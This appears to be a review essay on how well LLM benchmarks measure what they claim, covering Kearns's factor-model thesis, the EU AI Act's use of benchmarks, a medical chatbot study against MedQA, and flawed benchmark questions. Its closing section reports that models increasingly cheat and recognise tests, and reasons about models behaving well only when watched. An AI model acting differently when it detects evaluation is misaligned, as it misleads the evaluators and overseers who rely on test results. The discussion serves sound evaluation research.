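Kearns finds the three large factors easy to interpret. The first rises at the smallest model sizes and loads on counting objects, reading tables, working out dates and recommending films. The second rises at larger sizes and loads on sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third is present mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks with many steps, such as following the swapped balls.

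This pattern could also arise if the three factors are just easy, medium and hard tasks. Scores on tasks that language models begin to solve at about the same model size will correlate, whether or not the tasks require the same skill. This would explain why the first factor includes both film recommendation and date arithmetic, which seem to require different abilities.

### Experiment B: predicting an unseen subtask

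If the factors are real abilities, they should predict performance on tasks not used to estimate them. Kearns hid each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to learn how those abilities related to the hidden subtask, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This test is hard because it requires predicting performance above the range in the training data.

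The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model and 1.473 for the abilities from observational scaling laws. Kearns's method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks. His statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.637, so a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

That test treats the two sets of errors as independent, but they are paired by subtask, so a paired test suits the data better. Running one on the errors Kearns lists gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

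Most of the advantage comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, in which a language model uses a list of sightings during the day to work out when a person was free.

| Subtask | Error, structured capabilities | Error, observational scaling laws | Advantage to Kearns's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 4.208 |
| Navigate | 0.504 | 1.260 | 0.756 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 0.665 |
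| Ruin names | 0.351 | 0.974 | 0.623 |
| Other 15 subtasks, added up | 10.394 | 10.172 | −0.222 |
| All 19, added up | 21.963 | 27.993 | 6.030 |

The temporal sequences subtask accounts for 4.208 of the 6.030, or 70%. Without it, the average errors are 0.894 and 0.995. On the 15 subtasks outside the top four, observational scaling laws did slightly better overall.

The experiment also changed several things at once, so even a significant difference would not have shown that the error term was responsible. For his own model, Kearns estimated abilities from converted scores and included size and an error term. For the principal component analysis, he used raw scores, as Ruan and colleagues had.

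The same experiment also compared both methods with predictions from size alone, and this result was much clearer. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.561, and both methods did better on all 19 subtasks. A language model's other scores predict its performance on a new task far better than its size does.

### How new and how reliable the method is

Kearns calls his method the "first viable option" for quantifying the construct validity of language model evaluations. But *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, December 2024), which the thesis doesn't cite, presented a close precursor. Its model also makes unobserved skills depend on model size, and converts skills into scores through loadings and a curve that allows for guessing. Unlike Kearns's model, it includes the amount of training text.

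Maia Polo and colleagues found three skills using 12 benchmarks, and named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both model size and training text. They acknowledge that the names are subjective, and the third skill no longer made sense when they allowed for four skills.

In *Sloth*, a skill depends only on a language model's family, size and amount of training text, so two models that match on all three must have identical skills. Kearns adds a separate remainder, *u*, for each language model and a separate error for each subtask. Both additions matter to someone who wants to measure a particular system rather than forecast the next one in its family.

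Another problem is that leaderboard users submitted many slightly altered or merged versions of the same language models, and Kearns kept them all in his sample. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries from an earlier version of the leaderboard to 591 to remove near-duplicates. Their results were very similar in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which suggests that duplicates don't much alter the pattern of factors. The improvement in AIC would probably remain too. If only 591 of Kearns's models were distinct and each contributed the same evidence, the gain would still be over 400 points, against a penalty of 10.

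Shared ancestry is harder to deal with. Language models built from the same base model share its training data, so a peculiarity of that data could look like an ability. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) control for the base model when estimating abilities, which Kearns's method does not do.

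Kearns also acknowledges that his analysis is exploratory, meaning that the software could find any pattern and he interpreted the factors afterwards. He recommends a confirmatory study, in which researchers specify in advance which tasks should depend on which ability. He warns that his results can't establish that size causes ability or that ability causes scores, because he only observed existing language models and didn't alter any.

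The tasks are narrow as well. All are multiple choice, and the leaderboard's software picks the option to which the language model assigns the highest probability, so a model never fails to answer or gets the format wrong. Kearns describes the scenarios as contrived, and none tests whether a system is safe or follows its user's intentions.

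## What weak benchmarks mean for claims about capability, safety and policy

Doubts about benchmarks matter outside AI research because people make decisions on the basis of scores. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmark scores as evidence that a model has some ability or is safe.
2. A score is evidence of this only if the benchmark measures the ability, or the kind of safety, in question.
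3. The designers of many benchmarks haven't shown that theirs do.
4. Many claims about ability and safety therefore have less support than people assume.

The third step comes from the review, in which only about half of the papers offered any evidence of validity. Since that step is about missing evidence, the conclusion is also about missing evidence, and a claim without good support may still be true.

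Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write secure code. On a good test, 90% of models with this ability pass, as do 10% of those without it. If the model passes, the regulator should raise the estimate to 90%. But if the questions have leaked, so that 60% of models without the ability also pass, the regulator should raise it only to 60%. The leaked test tells the regulator little, but it gives no new reason to think that the model can't write secure code.

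### Kearns's policy case and the EU AI Act

In his thesis, Kearns names two harms that could follow when people misjudge what AI can do. Medical systems could go into use too early and hurt patients, and governments could misread AI's effect on jobs and respond badly. He gathers no evidence of his own on either. He cites an early version of an Oxford study of medical advice for the first, and an article by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne on generative AI and work for the second.

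He also points out that European law now refers to model capabilities. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Providers of such models have extra legal duties. Evaluators are to judge these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Kearns concludes that legislators have left technical experts to decide which capabilities count.

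The full text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, gives benchmarks a smaller role than the sentence he quotes does. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic), without needing a benchmark score. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model by its own decision, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for these decisions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the amount of training data and computation, and the model's benchmark results.

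European regulators therefore start from scale, but Kearns warns against confusing scale with ability. In his own experiment, predicting a model's score from its size alone produced about three times the error of predicting it from the model's other scores. But he measured parameters rather than training compute, and he studied open models on one set of tasks, so the result is of little use in deciding where to set a legal threshold. Compute also has an advantage as a legal test, because leaked questions and faulty answer keys can't change it.

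Benchmarks matter more for models that the compute rule may classify wrongly. A small model might be unusually capable, or the provider of a large one might argue that it lacks the capabilities regulators presume it has. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, benchmarks used to classify models should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. In other words, they should have predictive validity, but Article 51 contains no procedure for checking whether they do.

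The consequences of mistakes in classification became more serious in 2026. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Legislators amended the Act that year but didn't change the sentence that Kearns quotes. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

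The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review described the Act less exactly, as calling for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". Article 51 is about classifying models, and benchmarks are only one of the tools it permits.

### A test of medical advice

The best evidence that benchmark scores can fail to predict performance in real use comes from a medical study that Kearns cites but wasn't involved in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Bean led the study, and Mahdi was a senior author.

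Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. They revised each one until they all agreed on the right action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

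The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

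Information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and the conditions in participants' final answers were right only 39% of the time.

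The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these problems, the researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. MedQA is a popular benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark for people, but their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on MedQA while participants scored below 20%. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions also had no relationship to real participants' success across the scenarios.

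These results count against the claim that a model with medical knowledge will help a member of the public who consults it. In the review's terms, MedQA lacks ecological and predictive validity for that use. The results don't show that MedQA is a bad test of medical knowledge. The models clearly had that knowledge, since they could use it when they saw the whole scenario.

The gap in naming conditions may be smaller than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more would have had more chances to be right. The comparison on choosing an action doesn't have this problem, and it showed a much smaller gap.

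The participants were also imagining symptoms rather than experiencing them. The data are from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether the people using them will also do better. The study is therefore strong evidence that high benchmark scores don't always carry over to people's use of a model, but weak evidence about how useful chatbots were for medical advice in late 2026.

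Mahdi connected the medical study to the review in a press release by Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. He said that the work on construct validity "shows that many evaluations fail to measure what they claim to measure". That claim is stronger than the review's evidence supports, because the review didn't test what any benchmark measures. The medical study tested this for one benchmark and one use.

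### Errors in the questions

A benchmark can have a sensible design and still contain bad questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to find them without reading every one. The team, from Stanford University, started from the usual practice of summing up a model's ability in a single total score. If that practice is sound, they show, the chance that a model with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *z* must be

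1 / (1 + exp[−(*θ* − *z*)])

A model's chance of answering any question correctly rises with its ability, so models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others. If strong models keep missing a question that weak models get right, the question probably has a fault. The team ranked questions by how poorly they correlated with the rest and gave the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers, including doctors for the medical questions. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had flaws.

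One GSM8K problem asked about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars. The scoring software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself gave prices to two decimal places. The team judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid, and in 93% of those the fault was in the grading. This figure applies to the software behind one public leaderboard, and other software might accept both answers. Earlier researchers, who looked only for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, had found about 5% of GSM8K questions invalid. Even that distorted the rankings. After those researchers corrected the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second.

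Safety benchmarks have similar faults. In AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, one prompt used Australian slang to ask for a graphic novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The designers were testing whether models would produce a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores as a result.

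Truong and colleagues' method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, a limitation that bears on Kearns's work. A good question that requires a different skill can therefore look faulty. The team acknowledge this, and it is one reason they need human reviewers. The method also cannot detect a benchmark whose questions are consistent with each other but measure the wrong thing. MedQA, for example, could pass the check and still be a poor guide to whether patients get useful help.

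Stanford HAI's own news article, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), reported the 5% figure for GSM8K questions as 5% of all benchmarks. It also quoted Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, who called the reaction to their work "mixed". He said that most benchmark developers agree measurements should be more reliable, but that they are often reluctant to commit to continual corrections.

### How the press reported the review

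News coverage of the review in November 2025 was more dramatic than the review itself. Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* and wrote beneath it that the models are "dumber than you think". Other headlines presented the review as mainly about safety, including *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds* (Tom's Guide) and *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* (Computing).

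Bean's main point in the press release was that unless researchers share definitions and measure well, they can't easily tell real progress from the appearance of it. Mahdi told NBC News, and Gizmodo repeated, that a first grader who can add two and five hasn't shown a fifth grader's mastery of mathematical reasoning. Both statements are about what a score can establish, and neither implies that models are worse than people think.

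In their introduction, Bean and colleagues wrote that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if a benchmark's construct validity is low. Computing's reporter left out this important condition, writing that the flaws the team had found mean that scores may be irrelevant or misleading. The reporter also described the 445 benchmarks as among the most widely used, though the team had chosen them by conference and keyword, but correctly noted that the researchers hadn't examined companies' internal tests.

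Gizmodo's example of an invalid benchmark was GSM8K, which the review judged "generally valid" for school mathematics.

The headlines about safety also rest on little evidence. Only 8.1% of the reviewed benchmarks, or about 36, were mainly about alignment, the category closest to safety. Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often have contested definitions, but their main percentages cover all 445 benchmarks together, so readers can't tell whether safety tests are better or worse than the rest.

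Kearns co-wrote the opinion article, which appeared in *Transformer*, an online publication about AI. In it, Bean and colleagues compare benchmarks to the puzzle games on LinkedIn, where a player who finishes a sudoku quickly sees the claim that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". They are more optimistic than the headlines. They think benchmarks have become weaker partly because researchers have moved from testing whether software can read handwritten digits to testing whether it can reason, which is harder. They also write that scores keep rising while real applications are "much less effective", but the article gives no evidence for that.

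### Do benchmarks exaggerate ability?

Contamination and selective reporting raise scores, which fits Gizmodo's reading, but strict answer formats lower them by rejecting correct answers such as "$7.00". Bean and colleagues didn't measure the size of either effect, so their review can't show whether benchmarks exaggerate ability overall.

For safety, underestimating a model's capability can be more dangerous than overestimating it. When a company tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon, a low score is reassuring. But if the model scored low only because it put its answers in the wrong format, the company may release a model that is more dangerous than it realizes.

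Some abilities can now be shown without benchmarks. By late 2026, AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and software had checked every step of their proofs. Contamination can't explain such a result in the usual way, because there was no published solution for the model to memorise. Someone who only wants the proof also has no construct to validate, because it doesn't matter to them whether the system has the same "mathematical reasoning" as people. They are like Cronbach and Meehl's employer, who cares only whether a test picks out good workers.

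A proof shows that a system can solve one problem, but not how often it fails on similar ones or whether it would notice a mistake in a tax return. Answering those questions requires a representative sample of tasks, which is itself a benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have begun to cheat more and to recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators therefore have to work out how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it, he said. He thought the problem could lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios" if nobody fixes it.

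A model can detect that a situation looks like a test without having seen the questions, perhaps because the names are implausible or the task is too tidy. Secret or newly written questions, the standard defences against contamination, therefore don't solve this problem.

The review's checklist doesn't cover whether models can recognise a benchmark as a test. The closest items are controlling for unrelated tasks that may affect the results and checking whether failures have some cause other than the ability in question. A designer could extend these by giving models the same task in two versions, one obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing what they do.

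The problem also complicates Kearns's approach, which relies on agreement between benchmarks. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and badly otherwise. It will score well on every safety benchmark it recognises. If models differ in how well they recognise tests, their scores on these benchmarks will rise and fall together, and researchers using a latent factor model could mistake the pattern for a single ability called "safety". Convergent validity would look excellent, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, because they would share the same error. Researchers would need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the models behave in ordinary use.
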